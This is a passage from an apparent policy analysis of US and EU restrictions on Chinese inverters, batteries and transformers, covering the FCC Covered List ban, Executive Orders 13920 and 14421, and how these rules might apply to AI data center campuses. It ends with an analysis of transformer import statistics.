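Because of this dependence, analysts expect the August 2026 order on foreign grid equipment to affect storage more than transformers. Rystad found that American buyers had mostly moved away from Chinese transformers before the order, but that no other country can replace China's battery exports at the volumes AI campuses need. It also noted that the order covers uninterruptible power supplies that support critical infrastructure. Utility Dive reported that BloombergNEF, another research firm, also judged that storage faces more near-term risk than other industries.

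The order leaves open whether the restrictions apply to the battery cells or only to the electronics and software, according to St. John. The Energy Department has until December 24, 2026, to issue rules that could settle this. If the rules cover only the electronics and software, developers could keep buying Chinese cells and get the rest elsewhere. If they also cover the cells, some of the more than 23 GW of large storage projects already financed or under construction could be delayed or canceled.

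## The bans on foreign inverters in the United States and Europe

On July 28, 2026, the US Federal Communications Commission (FCC) banned the sale of new models of foreign-produced inverters in the United States. According to Axios' *Trump administration bans Chinese hardware with eye on AI race* (2026), AI data centers need inverters for their power supply, and the ban will probably hit China hardest. But it applies to every foreign country, and Chinese models that the FCC had already authorized can still be sold. The European Union has instead cut off its funding for projects that use Chinese inverters, and Lithuania restricts remote access from China.

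### The Covered List

Most electronic devices need FCC authorization before anyone can import, market or sell them in the United States. The Covered List identifies communications equipment and services that national security officials consider an unacceptable risk, and equipment on it cannot get a new authorization. According to a fact sheet on the ban, the FCC can add to the list only after those officials make a determination, which it must then carry out (FCC, 2026). A group of agencies convened by the White House sent the determination on inverters on July 27.

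The first entries, in 2021, named Chinese companies such as Huawei and ZTE. Some recent entries, including those for drones (December 2025), routers (March 2026) and inverters, cover whole types of foreign-produced equipment. An inverter is foreign-produced whether a German company makes it in Germany or an American company makes it in Mexico.

The determination gives two grounds, a supply chain vulnerability and a cybersecurity risk. The first applies to any foreign country. According to *Foreign Inverter Ban* (Martin, 2026), officials noted that US-headquartered manufacturers accounted for only 7% of US inverter shipments in 2020.

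A ban only on inverters made in China would also have missed most of those that Chinese companies sell in America. Wood Mackenzie's *US manufacturing poised to meet new inverter demand following FCC ban* reports that over the past ten years Chinese companies supplied more than 70 GW of the roughly 200 GW of solar inverters delivered to large and commercial American projects, mostly from factories in Southeast Asia. A ban based on ownership would have covered those inverters and exempted the German ones, and the Huawei entry was a precedent for such a ban.

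### The revision of August 20

The July definition confused buyers and manufacturers. The FCC (2026) replaced it on August 20, following a second determination, this one from the Pentagon (which the notices call the Department of War).

| Part of the test | July 28 | August 20 |
|---|---|---|
| Conversion | DC to AC, or AC to DC | DC to AC, including two-way devices |
| Link to the grid | Not considered | Must be intended to run in parallel with a utility and sometimes send it power |
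| Remote communication | Contains parts for Wi-Fi, cellular, Bluetooth or "similar connections" | Wired links count too, and so does a model built to accept such a part |
| Ways to count as American | Buy American content test | Content test, or eligibility for a manufacturing tax credit |

The new wording on the grid connection comes from UL 1741, a safety standard for equipment that connects generators and batteries to a utility. It took inverters that can't connect to the grid out of scope. Rectifiers, which only turn AC into DC, are also excluded.

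The rule became stricter for the inverters it still covered. Large plants often connect their inverters to the control room by cable, and the law firm Stoel Rives had argued in *It Happened* (2026) that the July text might cover only wireless links. Leading manufacturers were telling customers that the ban would not apply to their products, according to Wood Mackenzie. The August text explicitly covers Ethernet connections.

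The FCC's revision also weakened a workaround that Energy-Storage.news' *Concerns over lack of clarity, transparency as US bans foreign power inverters* had described. Under this workaround, a manufacturer ships a "headless" inverter without communication parts, and an American company adds them after import. Steptoe's *FCC substantially revises Covered List restrictions on foreign-produced power inverters* (2026) warns that removing the communication parts may no longer help, because the restrictions also cover models designed to accept them.

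That may have been a loss for security, because headless imports could have put more inverters under American control, as Sol-Ark says its Deye-built inverters are. But the foreign manufacturer would still have written the firmware inside them.

### How an inverter qualifies as American

Under the content test, which comes from federal purchasing rules, a manufacturer has to build the inverter in the United States, and the parts have to satisfy

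cost of American components / cost of all components > 0.65

The threshold rises to 0.75 for deliveries from 2029. An inverter with $100,000 of components, $70,000 of them American, would pass if delivered in December 2028 but fail if delivered in January 2029. Energy-Storage.news points out that some inverters from American factories could count as foreign because too many of their parts are imported.

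The August notice added a rule that an inverter also counts as American if it is eligible for the Section 45X tax credit, which rewards companies for making clean energy equipment in the United States. The Pentagon reasoned that Congress had already denied this credit to products made with material help from prohibited foreign entities, a category aimed largely at Chinese-controlled firms. In *Updated Foreign Inverter Ban* (2026), Martin says it is unclear whether those ownership rules apply when the FCC decides who is "eligible". The Pentagon's argument makes little sense if the FCC doesn't apply them.

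The content test has no such ownership rule. A Chinese company could build an inverter in Texas with 70% American components and update it from a server in China, and the inverter would still count as domestic. The company might struggle to find the components, though.

### Conditional approval

A manufacturer whose new model counts as foreign can ask the Pentagon or the Department of Homeland Security for a conditional approval, which exempts a particular inverter or a class of them. Applications are due by January 1, 2028. Stoel Rives read the guidance and found that applicants must disclose:

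- every owner with a stake of 5% or more, the nationality of directors and executives, and any foreign government influence
- each component and its country of origin, as well as the origin of the firmware and who owns the software updates
- a plan, with dates and spending, for setting up or expanding manufacturing in the United States

The firm calls this "an onshoring test, not a security audit". The guidance doesn't require a review of the code or an outside check of the firmware, and it includes no way to show that nobody can manipulate the inverter remotely. Officials may still weigh security, since they will know who controls the updates. But a manufacturer with an excellent design and no plans for an American factory would have a poor chance.

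The FCC told Martin that approvals would probably last 18 to 24 months, although some drones have received approvals with no end date. Officials have full discretion over who gets approval, and people in the industry told Energy-Storage.news that this discretion invites favoritism. They cited the similar ban on routers, under which the American company Netgear got approval quickly and no Chinese manufacturer had appeared on the approved list.

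### Models already on sale

The ban does not require anyone to remove or stop using an inverter. Importers can keep bringing in models that the FCC authorized before July 28, and those authorizations don't expire. The ban also doesn't affect purchases by the federal government.

Proving that a model was authorized can be difficult. Energy-Storage.news found that the FCC's records list the radio parts inside inverters rather than the complete products, so it was unclear in July what counted as a "previously authorized" inverter. Euclid Power's *Key takeaways from the FCC's inverter restrictions* (2026) adds that manufacturers of large inverters commonly declare compliance themselves and that no public database lists models declared this way, so the buyer has to ask for the paperwork.

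FCC rules normally let a manufacturer make limited changes to an authorized device without applying again, but not once the device is on the Covered List. The listing would therefore have blocked firmware updates even for inverters installed years ago. On the day of the ban, the FCC waived that restriction until at least January 1, 2029, for software and firmware updates that protect users, including security patches and updates that keep a device working. The waiver covers only models authorized before the ban and doesn't extend to hardware changes.

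Stoel Rives reports that the FCC had granted similar waivers for drones and routers because cutting off security patches would defeat the purpose of the listing. A waiver also leaves the manufacturer able to load new code, an ability the government fears it could misuse. Unpatched flaws are the more immediate risk, since intruders already exploit them.

### The government's case without a hidden device

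Six months before the ban, the Energy Department had reported no definitive evidence of malicious wireless functions in about 30 inverters. The government's stated reason for the ban doesn't depend on finding such functions. According to the determination quoted in the FCC's July notice, remote connectivity "could enable foreign firms to turn off the inverters", collect data or give foreign governments access. Such remote connections are ordinary and documented, and Deye had already shown that a manufacturer can use its own system to stop inverters abroad.

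Even so, some supporters of the ban cite the hidden radios as fact. The Republican Study Committee's *Trump Administration Delivers RSC's Call Ban Chinese Power Inverters* says Reuters revealed that Chinese inverters across the country "carry hidden communication devices", which goes well beyond what Reuters' unnamed sources claimed. The FCC's *What They Are Saying* (2026), a collection of endorsements, includes a milder version of the claim from the America First Policy Institute. It also includes praise from Enphase and SolarEdge, which make inverters in the United States and stand to gain from the ban.

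The government's argument is stronger when it doesn't rely on the radios, but it applies equally to models already on sale. If a foreign company's ability to switch off an inverter is an unacceptable risk, a model authorized in June 2026 is as risky as one submitted in August. The government probably spared the older models because the country could not replace them. Martin remarks that officials justified restricting imports, "without irony", as a way to prevent disruption of the inverter supply.

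### Objections from the industry and from China

Investors were mostly unconcerned. *Trump admin bans 'new' foreign-made inverters. What does that mean?* quotes an analyst at the investment bank TD Cowen who saw the ban as "kind of a non-event" as long as existing models stayed on sale. Developers worried more about later years, when manufacturers will discontinue those models. A developer that asks to connect a project to the grid has to name the inverter it will use. If that model is no longer available, Energy-Storage.news reports, the developer may have to withdraw the application and start again, which can add years.

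Estimates differ on how fast American factories can fill the gap. *US ban on Chinese inverters would harm local power industry, firms warn* (Xu, 2026) reports that Sungrow, a Chinese manufacturer, told investors before the ban that American brands held about 10% of the market and that a full domestic supply chain could take five years to build. Electrek's *Trump weaponizes FCC to ban new foreign-made connected solar inverters* reports that the testing firm Intertek CEA expects American factories to supply 40% of solar and battery demand in 2027. Wood Mackenzie is more optimistic and forecasts more than 100 GW of American manufacturing capacity by the end of 2027, at higher prices. Its forecast is based on announced factories, whose inverters may not meet the content test.

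China's commerce ministry called the ban "a typical act of market distortion and unilateral bullying" and said it discriminated against Chinese companies "under the guise of 'non-discrimination'", according to China Daily's *China opposes US over import ban* (2026). The ministry is probably right that the ban discriminates in effect, although the written rule applies equally to German and Chinese factories. Chinese companies have held nearly half of the American market for large and commercial solar inverters in recent years, and the approval process lets officials favor their competitors. The ministry also promised countermeasures but didn't say what they would be. Limits on exports of battery cells or cathode material would hurt AI campuses far more than the inverter ban.

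### Lithuania and the European Union

In November 2024, Lithuania's parliament passed a law that blocks remote access from China to solar, wind and battery sites above 100 kilowatts, according to Reuters' 2025 story on the inverter radios. PV Tech's *EU must 'act now' to support inverter manufacturers* reports that the lawmakers cited cybersecurity concerns. Under the law, a Chinese inverter could in principle stay if the owner cut its link to the manufacturer. But Reuters described the law as effectively restricting Chinese inverters, presumably because many of them depend on that link for monitoring and service.

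In April 2026 the European Commission adopted interim guidance that bars EU-funded projects from using solar and battery inverters from "high-risk" countries. SMM's *EU Funding Restrictions Target High-Risk Suppliers* (2026) lists China, Russia, Iran and North Korea among them. The rule was due to take effect in November 2026 for grid-connected projects and in April 2027 for off-grid ones, according to S&P Global's *EU PV, storage inverter funding ban could reflect shift toward clean energy* (2026).

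Under the EU restriction, installed inverters can keep operating, and national governments can still buy Chinese ones with their own money, DW reported. Wood Mackenzie estimates that the restriction affects about 14% of European solar demand and 12% of battery deployments from 2026 through 2030. In PV Tech's *EU's Chinese inverter ban could affect 14% of future solar demand*, a Wood Mackenzie analyst says roughly 80% of European demand is privately or nationally funded, and that Chinese dominance there "will remain intact for now". A privately financed AI campus in Europe can therefore still install Chinese inverters unless a national rule like Lithuania's prevents it.

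Broader restrictions were still undecided when these accounts appeared. The Commission has proposed revising the EU's Cybersecurity Act to give itself more power to keep Chinese companies out of critical infrastructure in all member states. It is also encouraging national governments to copy the funding restriction, according to PVTIME's *New EU Controls on Chinese Inverters*.

European objections are mainly about cost and speed. Euronext's *EU curbs Chinese inverters risk slowing solar rollout over security fears* puts the price of an EU-made inverter 20 to 40% above a Chinese one, which adds about 2% to the cost of a solar installation. The Czech Solar Association, whose members include Huawei, predicts that installations will fall by at least two-thirds. A 2% increase in cost seems too small to explain that drop, unless buyers can't get other inverters. According to Renewable Energy Industry,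 the European manufacturers' lobby ESMC claims, based on an S&P analysis, that more than 53 GW of non-Chinese inverter capacity is available for European demand, close to what the EU installed in 2025.

### Rules about origin and rules about function

The FCC's ban covers inverters based on their function (what they can do and who can control them), then blocks some of those based on their origin (where they were built or who owns the manufacturer). An inverter can fall under the ban because it communicates remotely, and securing that communication, however well, does not exempt it.

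The FCC ban would block a new inverter from a German manufacturer until the manufacturer won an approval, even if the inverter took commands only over the owner's local network and loaded new firmware only when someone on site turned a key. Lithuania's law would allow it. The FCC allows the inverter that the Chinese company makes in Texas and connects to a server in China, while Lithuania requires the owner to cut that connection. In both cases, Lithuania's law addresses the risk of sabotage better.

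Origin matters more for loss of supply, because a firewall can't replace spare parts cut off by an embargo. Origin is also easier to check than firmware or remote access. An official can verify a factory's address and a list of components, but firmware can change after an inspection, and a rule about remote access works only if someone keeps checking the connections at each site.

Neither kind of rule would have stopped the attack in Poland. A rule about function could have helped if it had also required owners to change default passwords and close exposed logins.

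### Inverters for AI campuses

The ban probably covers most new inverter models for the large batteries at AI campuses and for the solar plants that supply them. Grid operators need to monitor and control these batteries and solar plants, so inverters without remote communication would be of little use there. Equipment inside the data center is mostly exempt. The law firm Davis Wright Tremaine (2026) considers ordinary UPS units and rectifiers less likely to fall within the revised definition. Newer UPS models that sometimes send power back to the utility fit the definition more closely, and a buyer would need to check each one.

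The ban exempts inverters that can't connect to the grid because the Pentagon says their failure has only "local impacts" that site operators can generally manage themselves. But a local failure could still stop all the computers on a campus running on bridge power. The ban protects the public grid, so operators that make their own power have to manage this risk themselves.

Campuses that use batteries have more alternatives to Chinese suppliers than large solar plants do. St. John reports that EPC Power and Tesla already make battery inverters on a large scale in the United States, and the Spanish company Power Electronics is expanding there. Chinese companies hold about 60% of the American market for inverters in large solar projects, and domestic capacity to make those inverters is less certain.

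Euclid Power expects the main risk to come in two to four years, when manufacturers replace the models now on sale. It also considers new grid-forming inverters vulnerable if they were still awaiting certification in July. A battery-backed campus needs grid-forming inverters when it is cut off from the grid. If a campus is built in stages, the inverter used in the first stage could be discontinued by the third, and its foreign successor could lack approval.

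Spares can run out in the same way. Suppose a 200 MW battery has 50 inverters of 4 MW each, and 2% of them fail beyond repair every year. The owner needs one replacement a year, or 15 over a 15-year life. If a chip goes out of production during that time, the manufacturer may want to redesign a circuit board, but the waiver for firmware does not allow that. Euclid Power advises owners to secure spares while the current model is still authorized. It also notes that the FCC adopted a procedure in December 2025 for stopping further imports of equipment it has already authorized, so even authorized models may not stay available.

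For now, a developer can legally buy an authorized Chinese inverter for an AI campus with the same remote access as before the ban. The campus is safer only if its owner blocks or controls that access. The executive order President Trump signed on August 26 could go further because it can also apply to equipment already in service.

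## The 2020 and 2026 presidential orders on foreign grid equipment

President Trump has signed two executive orders that let the Department of Energy (DOE) ban foreign grid equipment, one on May 1, 2020, and a broader one on August 26, 2026. DOE has banned purchases under these orders only once. That ban covered a limited number of utilities that supply defense sites, and DOE withdrew it after about three months. The 2026 order could apply to part of an AI campus, but how much depends on rules that DOE had not published by early December 2026.

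### The 2020 order and how it ended

The White House's *Executive Order on Securing the United States Bulk-Power System* (Executive Order 13920) declared a national emergency because foreign adversaries were "increasingly creating and exploiting vulnerabilities" in the bulk-power system, which is the transmission network plus the generation that keeps it reliable. The order relied on the International Emergency Economic Powers Act (IEEPA), which lets a president block transactions involving foreign property after declaring an emergency.

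The order immediately made it illegal to acquire, import or install equipment from companies in any country the United States considers a foreign adversary, but it did not make clear exactly what the ban covered, according to Norton Rose Fulbright's *Trump Bans More Power Equipment*. DOE was supposed to issue clarifying rules within 150 days, by September 28. On October 5, a DOE official said the department was still reviewing 98 public comments and would propose rules "later this fall", according to Power Magazine's *Mixed Reactions on Looming DOE NOPR for Bulk Power System Security*. Meanwhile, utilities and manufacturers complained that they did not know which components they could buy.

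DOE never issued those rules. Mayer Brown's *Another One Bites the Dust* (2021) records a single measure under the order, a prohibition dated December 17, 2020. It covered certain equipment from Chinese-linked suppliers and, S&P Global reported, applied to utilities that supplied critical defense facilities at 69 kV or higher. Under the legal definition quoted in Akin Gump's *US Department of Energy Revokes December 2020 Prohibition Order*, such a facility must be in the 48 contiguous states or the District of Columbia, be critical to national defense, and depend on an outside electricity supplier whose failure would disrupt it. DOE did not disclose how many sites qualified.

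Department of Energy documents show that President Biden suspended the 2020 order for 90 days starting on January 20, 2021, four days after the prohibition took effect. The department's FAQ (2021) explains that the suspension did not rescind the order, although T&D World's *Trump blocks some foreign-made grid equipment in US, citing national emergency* reports that Biden revoked it.

On April 20, when the 90 days ran out, the Department of Energy revoked the December prohibition but not the executive order it was issued under. The department's *Securing the United States Bulk-Power System Executive Order* (2021) says it wanted a stable policy environment before the emergency expired on May 1. A declared emergency lapses after a year unless the president renews it, so Biden could end this one by not renewing it. Trump declared a new emergency in 2026 instead of continuing the old one, which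 is consistent with the old one having lapsed.

DOE revoked the prohibition without finding that Chinese equipment was safe. In the revocation notice, as Akin Gump quotes it, DOE still warned that hostile states were targeting critical infrastructure, "with increasing focus on the energy sector". On the same day, DOE asked the public for ideas on a replacement policy.

### What DOE must find before it can ban a purchase

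The 2026 order is Executive Order 14421, though the White House first published it as 14420 and many articles still use that number. The White House's *Declaring a National Emergency to Secure the United States Bulk-Power System* (2026) gives the growth of data centers and AI as one reason for acting, because that growth has made the country more dependent on reliable electricity. It warns that foreign equipment "might have digital backdoors", though it does not claim that anyone has found one, and that a trade disruption could cut off the supply of equipment.

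Headlines called the order a ban, but it prohibits no purchase until DOE acts. The energy secretary, working with other agencies, has to make two findings about a transaction:

1. The equipment has a link to a "Covered Foreign Entity", a term that includes China and the companies it controls. The link exists if such an entity, or someone under its ownership, control, jurisdiction or direction, designed, developed, made or supplied the equipment or a critical component. Software, firmware, maintenance and remote access count too.
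2. The transaction poses an undue risk of sabotage, unauthorized access or supply disruption to the bulk-power system, an undue risk of catastrophe for critical infrastructure or the economy, or some other unacceptable risk to national security.

A service alone can be enough for the first finding, so a transformer built in South Korea would have the necessary link if a company in Shanghai ran its monitoring service. Even a transformer with no electronics could in principle fail the test, because the second finding can be based only on supply.

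Three further conditions narrow the ban, and each is hard to apply. One is that the equipment must be "foreign-produced", which the order defines as "not manufactured, produced, or assembled in the United States". Under a literal reading, final assembly in Texas would exempt a battery system even if a Chinese company owned the factory and ran the software. Steptoe's *Executive Order 14420 National Emergency Declaration Imposes New Restrictions* advises companies to look at where components come from "regardless of the country of final production". That caution is sensible, but the wording about components is part of the first finding, which DOE makes only about foreign-produced equipment. An imported inverter or controller would still have to pass the test on its own, because both are on the order's list of equipment.

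For the ban to apply, a foreign country or one of its nationals must also have some interest in the property. Suppose an American distributor owns Chinese-made inverters outright and sells them from a warehouse in Ohio. The manufacturer may have no remaining interest in them, in which case the ban would not cover the sale. But the ban could apply if the manufacturer has a service contract, or if DOE decides that the manufacturer's rights in the firmware count as an interest.

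The last condition is that someone "initiated" the transaction after August 26, 2026. The order does not define "initiated," as Davis Wright Tremaine notes. This could matter a great deal to campuses, because large transformers often take two years or more to arrive. A developer might have ordered one in June 2026 for import in March 2028 and installation that May. If the purchase date decides when the transaction was initiated, the transformer is exempt. But the order treats acquisition, importation, transfer and installation each as a transaction, so DOE could decide that the importation and installation were initiated in 2028. The developer's contract would not exempt the transformer, because the prohibitions apply "notwithstanding any contract entered into" before the presidential order.

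### Who counts as a Covered Foreign Entity

The definition covers countries subject to a US arms embargo or sanctions under federal arms-export rules. Bonner (2026), in *Trump bulk power equipment ban sparks industry pushback*, counts 24 of them and calls China the most significant. DOE can add others after finding that their conduct harms American national security or foreign policy. The definition also covers any person or company that a covered government owns, controls, directs or has jurisdiction over.

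EO 14421's definition already covers China. *EO 14421 RFI* (2026), a blog post by the consultancy Ampyx Cyber, states that companies cannot know which countries are covered until DOE publishes its rules, but that is true only of any countries DOE might add and any individual companies it might name.

Because jurisdiction is enough, the definition covers some companies with no Chinese owner. A European manufacturer's subsidiary in Changzhou is subject to Chinese law, so the transformers it makes there have the necessary link. Latitude Media's *Three questions left open by Trump’s bulk power executive order* lists the treatment of Chinese manufacturers in countries the order does not target as an open question. The definition does seem to cover their wholly owned factories in countries such as Mexico or Vietnam, since a covered company owns them.

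The order is harder to apply to minority stakes and licenses. It sets no percentage at which a stake amounts to control. Ford's planned battery cells in Kentucky use technology licensed from CATL, so a Chinese company arguably "designed" or "developed" them. But Ford will make them in the United States, so they would not be foreign-produced.

### Equipment already in service

The order lets DOE impose conditions on equipment acquired or installed before August 26. DOE can require owners to identify, isolate, monitor, secure, disconnect, replace or remove it. An owner can keep using a Chinese-made transformer unless DOE makes the required findings and then imposes a condition. The law firm Pillsbury's description of existing equipment as "not fully grandfathered" is therefore more accurate than Ampyx Cyber's headline, "Nothing Is Grandfathered".

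Before it orders anyone to isolate, disconnect, replace or remove equipment, DOE must consider the effects on reliability and safety, whether secure replacements are available, and whether essential services would continue. It only has to consider these factors, so it could still order a removal that would cause a long outage. DOE may also phase in the requirements.

This power applies to equipment acquired or installed before the order, while the transaction ban applies at purchase or installation. If DOE allowed a battery purchase in 2027 and learned in 2029 that the manufacturer could disable the battery remotely, neither provision would clearly apply. DOE would probably rely on a separate clause that has no date limit and authorizes it to order the replacement of equipment posing "an unacceptable risk to national security".

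Clifford Chance's *US power grid supply chain restrictions* (2026) notes that the order does not specify whether the government would compensate projects that have to remove and replace equipment, and does not offer them relief from deadlines under federally regulated transmission tariffs. A campus owner who removed a battery could therefore have to pay for the replacement and also miss the date for connecting to the grid.

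DOE can also license a purchase that the order would otherwise prohibit, or approve one on condition that the buyer reduces the risk. For a battery, DOE might require an American-run control system with no connection to the manufacturer.

DOE can also publish a list of pre-qualified vendors and equipment that would be exempt from the ban, so buyers would not need a separate review of every purchase. But the order preserves DOE's authority to prohibit transactions with vendors on the list. Morgan Lewis' *Bulk-Power System Executive Order Adds a New Grid Supply Chain Compliance Layer* (2026) lists the procedure for revoking a vendor's status as an open question.

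### The request for information and the rules due in December

The order gives DOE 120 days, until December 24, 2026, to publish rules, but requires them only "as needed". By February 22, 2027, DOE must also recommend changes to federal purchasing regulations. These changes would not directly affect a privately funded campus.

DOE published a request for information on September 9 and took comments until October 9. McGuireWoods' *DOE Issues Request for Information on Securing U.S. Bulk-Power System* (2026) summarizes the topics, which include which equipment and transactions the order covers, how to trace foreign ownership through a supply chain, how to judge a transaction's risk, and how much American factories can supply. DOE also asked for estimates of compliance costs.

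Four of the questions concern installed equipment, according to Ampyx Cyber. DOE asks what records owners keep about the maker, firmware version and remote-access routes, and what those records commonly lack. It also asks which measures could work short of removal, such as separating networks, replacing firmware or stocking spares. The other two questions are what studies should be done before equipment is disconnected, and how to check that a protective measure still works years later. DOE evidently does not assume that owners know what they have, and it is considering remedies that leave the hardware in place.

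Some respondents pressed for speed, including the AE+AI Coalition, whose letter Targeted News Service lists under the headline that DOE "Faces Urgent Need" to secure the system. Walton (2026), in *Trump declares emergency, moves to block some foreign-made equipment from grid*, reports that grid equipment manufacturers wanted clearer rules, particularly for software and digital products whose country of origin may be hard to determine. For example, a program might have an American publisher, Indian developers and open-source code from several other countries, and the order does not specify which of these determines its origin.

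Energy storage companies had similar complaints. One person directly involved in the comment process told Bonner that the order "doesn't really provide a lot of exact details", and that companies could not tell how far back it might apply to existing projects. Many commenters asked DOE to build on the cybersecurity standards of NERC, the grid reliability organization, rather than invent new ones. Utilities are familiar with those standards, but the standards would do little for AI campuses because they don't cover most equipment on the customer's side of the meter.

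DOE appears to have issued no rule between the close of comments and early December. It missed the equivalent deadline in 2020 and could do so again without ending the order. Morgan Lewis says DOE might make findings or impose conditions on particular equipment before it finishes the rules.

The delay already affects buyers, because few will sign a large contract for equipment that DOE might prohibit before it arrives. *Trump grid order likely to cause energy storage delays, cancellations* (Martucci, 2026) reports that the research firm BloombergNEF expects projects to be delayed or cancelled. The firm attributes this partly to other measures, including Treasury guidance that limits tax credits to projects without certain foreign suppliers, so the order's own effect is hard to measure.

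### Does the order reach an AI campus?

DOE has not said how the 2026 order applies to data centers, so any answer has to come from the order's text. The order applies to any person under US jurisdiction, whereas the 2020 prohibition applied only to certain utilities, so a data center campus is not exempt just because it is private. Coverage depends on whether the equipment belongs to the bulk-power system.

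The order covers only items "used in bulk-power system substations, control rooms, or power generating stations", and its examples include transformers, protective relays, turbines, backup generators and batteries. It defines the bulk-power system as the facilities needed to operate an interconnected transmission network, plus energy from generation "needed to maintain electric system reliability". This includes transmission lines of 69 kV or more but not facilities used in local distribution.

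The order probably does not cover listed equipment everywhere it is used. The list gives examples of items used at three kinds of place, so a backup generator is most clearly covered when it is at one of them, such as a transmission substation. The order's mention of AI as a reason does not bring data centers into its scope, because a statement of purpose can guide how officials read an unclear definition but does not replace it.

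**A private 345 kV substation** is the part of a campus that the order most likely reaches. In one common layout, the utility cuts an existing transmission line and brings both ends into the customer's substation. Power traveling between two distant points then passes through the campus's switchgear, so that switchgear is necessary for operating the network.

The case for exemption is stronger for a campus at the end of a dedicated line, because the network can run without the campus. But if the campus's high-voltage breakers and relays don't disconnect a fault quickly, relays farther away will cut off other customers, so DOE could reasonably consider that equipment part of the network.

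It is less clear whether the order covers the large transformers. They take power out of the network for one customer, so an owner might call them local distribution. Federal regulators usually identify local distribution by looking for facilities that are close to customers, fed from one direction and at a reduced voltage, with power flowing in but rarely out. A transformer that lowers 345 kV to 34.5 kV for a single campus has some of these features, but its high-voltage side is at five times the order's 69 kV threshold. "Substation transformers" are also on the list. DOE would probably treat these transformers as covered, but the owner would have a real argument against that. The 34.5 kV cables and switchgear beyond the transformers look much more like local distribution.

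An off-grid gas plant is probably outside the order because a plant with no grid connection cannot maintain the grid's reliability. The order's title, stated emergency and definitions all concern the bulk-power system, and an isolated plant is not part of an interconnected network. However, the order's list includes turbines and generators of every size, and "power generating stations" could mean any power plant if read on its own. A large campus that moves power between its own buildings at 138 kV is a more complicated case, because the order includes transmission lines above 69 kV and does not require them to be connected to the public grid.

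The answer could change when the campus gets its utility connection. Many developers plan to use gas plants as bridge power, then keep running them in parallel with the grid. If grid operators then rely on the plant, its turbines and controllers might become bulk-power equipment years after the developer bought them. Because the purchase would have been lawful, DOE would need to use its replacement authority or show that the developer had structured the project to evade the order.

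The order lists uninterruptible power supplies (UPSs) "supporting critical infrastructure". A data center operator could easily read this as covering its own UPS, because the federal government counts information technology among its critical infrastructure sectors. But a UPS beside a server hall runs at about 480 volts and is not in a substation, a grid control room or a power plant. On a narrower reading, the phrase means a UPS that keeps one of those sites working, such as the batteries behind a transmission control room.

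The narrower reading fits the sentence better, but it makes the words "supporting critical infrastructure" almost redundant, because a transmission control room is always critical infrastructure. Another clause excludes items with "broader application beyond the bulk-power system" if that application is unrelated to the order's security concerns. Offices and hospitals also use UPS units, which suggests that the clause excludes them. But the order lists data centers' dependence on electricity among its concerns, so DOE could say that their use of a UPS is related. A server-hall UPS is probably outside the order, but this is the least certain of the three cases.

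It is also unclear whether the order covers campus batteries, but for a different reason. According to Bonner, the order targets batteries that interface with lines of 69 kV or higher and excludes distributed energy resources, which are small generators and batteries on local networks. A 200 MW campus battery is not small, but it might connect at 34.5 kV on the customer's side of the meter. Whether it "interfaces" with the transmission line on the other side of the transformer depends on DOE's rules. DOE has a stronger case for including the battery if the utility needs it to connect the campus.

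The Commerce Department could close some of these gaps. One of its offices can restrict foreign information and communications technology, whether or not it is grid equipment. In principle, that office might be able to restrict a network-connected UPS that DOE's order does not cover. But Troutman Pepper Locke's *Currents of Control* describes the office's "apparent sidelining" under the current administration and notes that the 2026 order gives DOE the main responsibility instead.

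### Country of origin and capability

The argument for the order is that it covers what earlier measures did not. The FCC's ban applies only to new inverter models. DOE can now examine installed equipment, transformers and batteries as well as inverters, and who services them. SAFE, a Washington energy-security group, called the order "an important and overdue step" because manufacturing, AI and defense production are increasing the need for reliable power. It also asked DOE for a targeted, risk-based process.

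Critics accept the aim but object to the method. *Trump ban on foreign grid components sparks industry concern over cost, practicality* (Trabish, 2026) sums up their view that restrictions based on geography instead of function and capability "miss the point and threaten investment". Storage companies told Bonner anonymously that DOE should regulate technical risk rather than country of origin. Many of them depend on Chinese cells, so they have a commercial reason to say this, but the argument can still be judged on its merits.

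The order could cover a battery controller made by a Chinese company even if the campus has cut every connection to the manufacturer. A Swedish company's controller that is reachable from the internet and still has its default password would be far easier to attack, but the order could not cover it unless it used some Chinese component or service.

The order cannot deal with such weaknesses in other countries' equipment, as the critics say. But a purely technical test of a device would not show whether a hostile government can compel its manufacturer to misuse it.

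The order requires DOE to find a risk in addition to considering where equipment comes from. How much this requirement restrains DOE will depend on how it groups equipment. Because the order lets DOE consider transactions as a class, it could write a rule about battery management systems that accept updates from China, which would take both capability and origin into account. It could also write a rule about all Chinese-made batteries, which would treat cells the same as the electronics that control them, even though cells cannot receive commands.

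Either kind of rule could also leave projects without equipment. The order requires DOE to consider whether secure replacements exist before it removes installed equipment, but not before it bans a new purchase. A campus under construction could therefore lose the right to install a transformer even if no other manufacturer could deliver a replacement for two years.

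## How much Chinese-made power equipment American data centers buy

American data centers have turned to Chinese transformer factories for faster delivery, but no public record shows how much they have bought. Customs data give a product's type, value and country of origin, but not whether a utility or a data center ordered it, or who owns the factory that made it.

The published figures also seem to contradict each other. The United States imported more than 8,000 high-power transformers from China in the first ten months of 2025, up from fewer than 1,500 in all of 2022, according to a Wood Mackenzie count published by Bloomberg and repeated in Tom's Hardware's *Half of planned US data center builds have been delayed or canceled*. Yet the Coalition for a Prosperous America puts China's share of transformer imports by value at 10% in 2025, down from 27% in 2020. *Power Surge*, a report to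 Congress by the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission, states that China supplies over half of the low-voltage transformers the United States imports.

All three can be true, because they measure different things.

### What the customs heading covers

The Coalition's percentages are for customs heading 8504, which covers much more than transformers.

| Code | Products |
|---|---|
| 8504.10 | Ballasts for lamps |
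| 8504.21 | Liquid-filled transformers up to 0.65 MVA |
| 8504.22 | Liquid-filled transformers from 0.65 to 10 MVA |
| 8504.23 | Liquid-filled transformers above 10 MVA |
| 8504.31 to 8504.34 | Other transformers, mostly dry, from under 1 kVA to above 0.5 MVA |
| 8504.40 | Static converters, including power supplies, rectifiers and inverters |
| 8504.50 and 8504.90 | Other inductors, and parts |

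American customs codes divide the group above 10 MVA further. Units above 100 MVA, the kind that links a campus to the transmission grid, have their own ten-digit code, as Wove's tariff look-up page *TBEA 140 MVA Ultra-High Voltage Transformer from China* shows. The same heading also covers laptop chargers. If a company moves its charger production from China to Vietnam, China's share of "transformer" imports falls even if imports of actual transformers stay the same.

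Mexico's share of imports is much larger when only actual transformers are counted. In the Coalition's data, Mexico supplied $6.3 billion of the $35.4 billion that the United States imported under the heading in 2025, or 18%. The Climate Leadership Council's *Grid Supply Chain Security* (2026) counted only the codes for actual transformers, from July 2025 to July 2026, and found a share of 34%. The two periods only partly overlap, but that is unlikely to explain a share almost twice as large. Much of the heading must consist of other products, of which Mexico supplies a smaller share. China's share of actual transformers could therefore be well above or below 10%.

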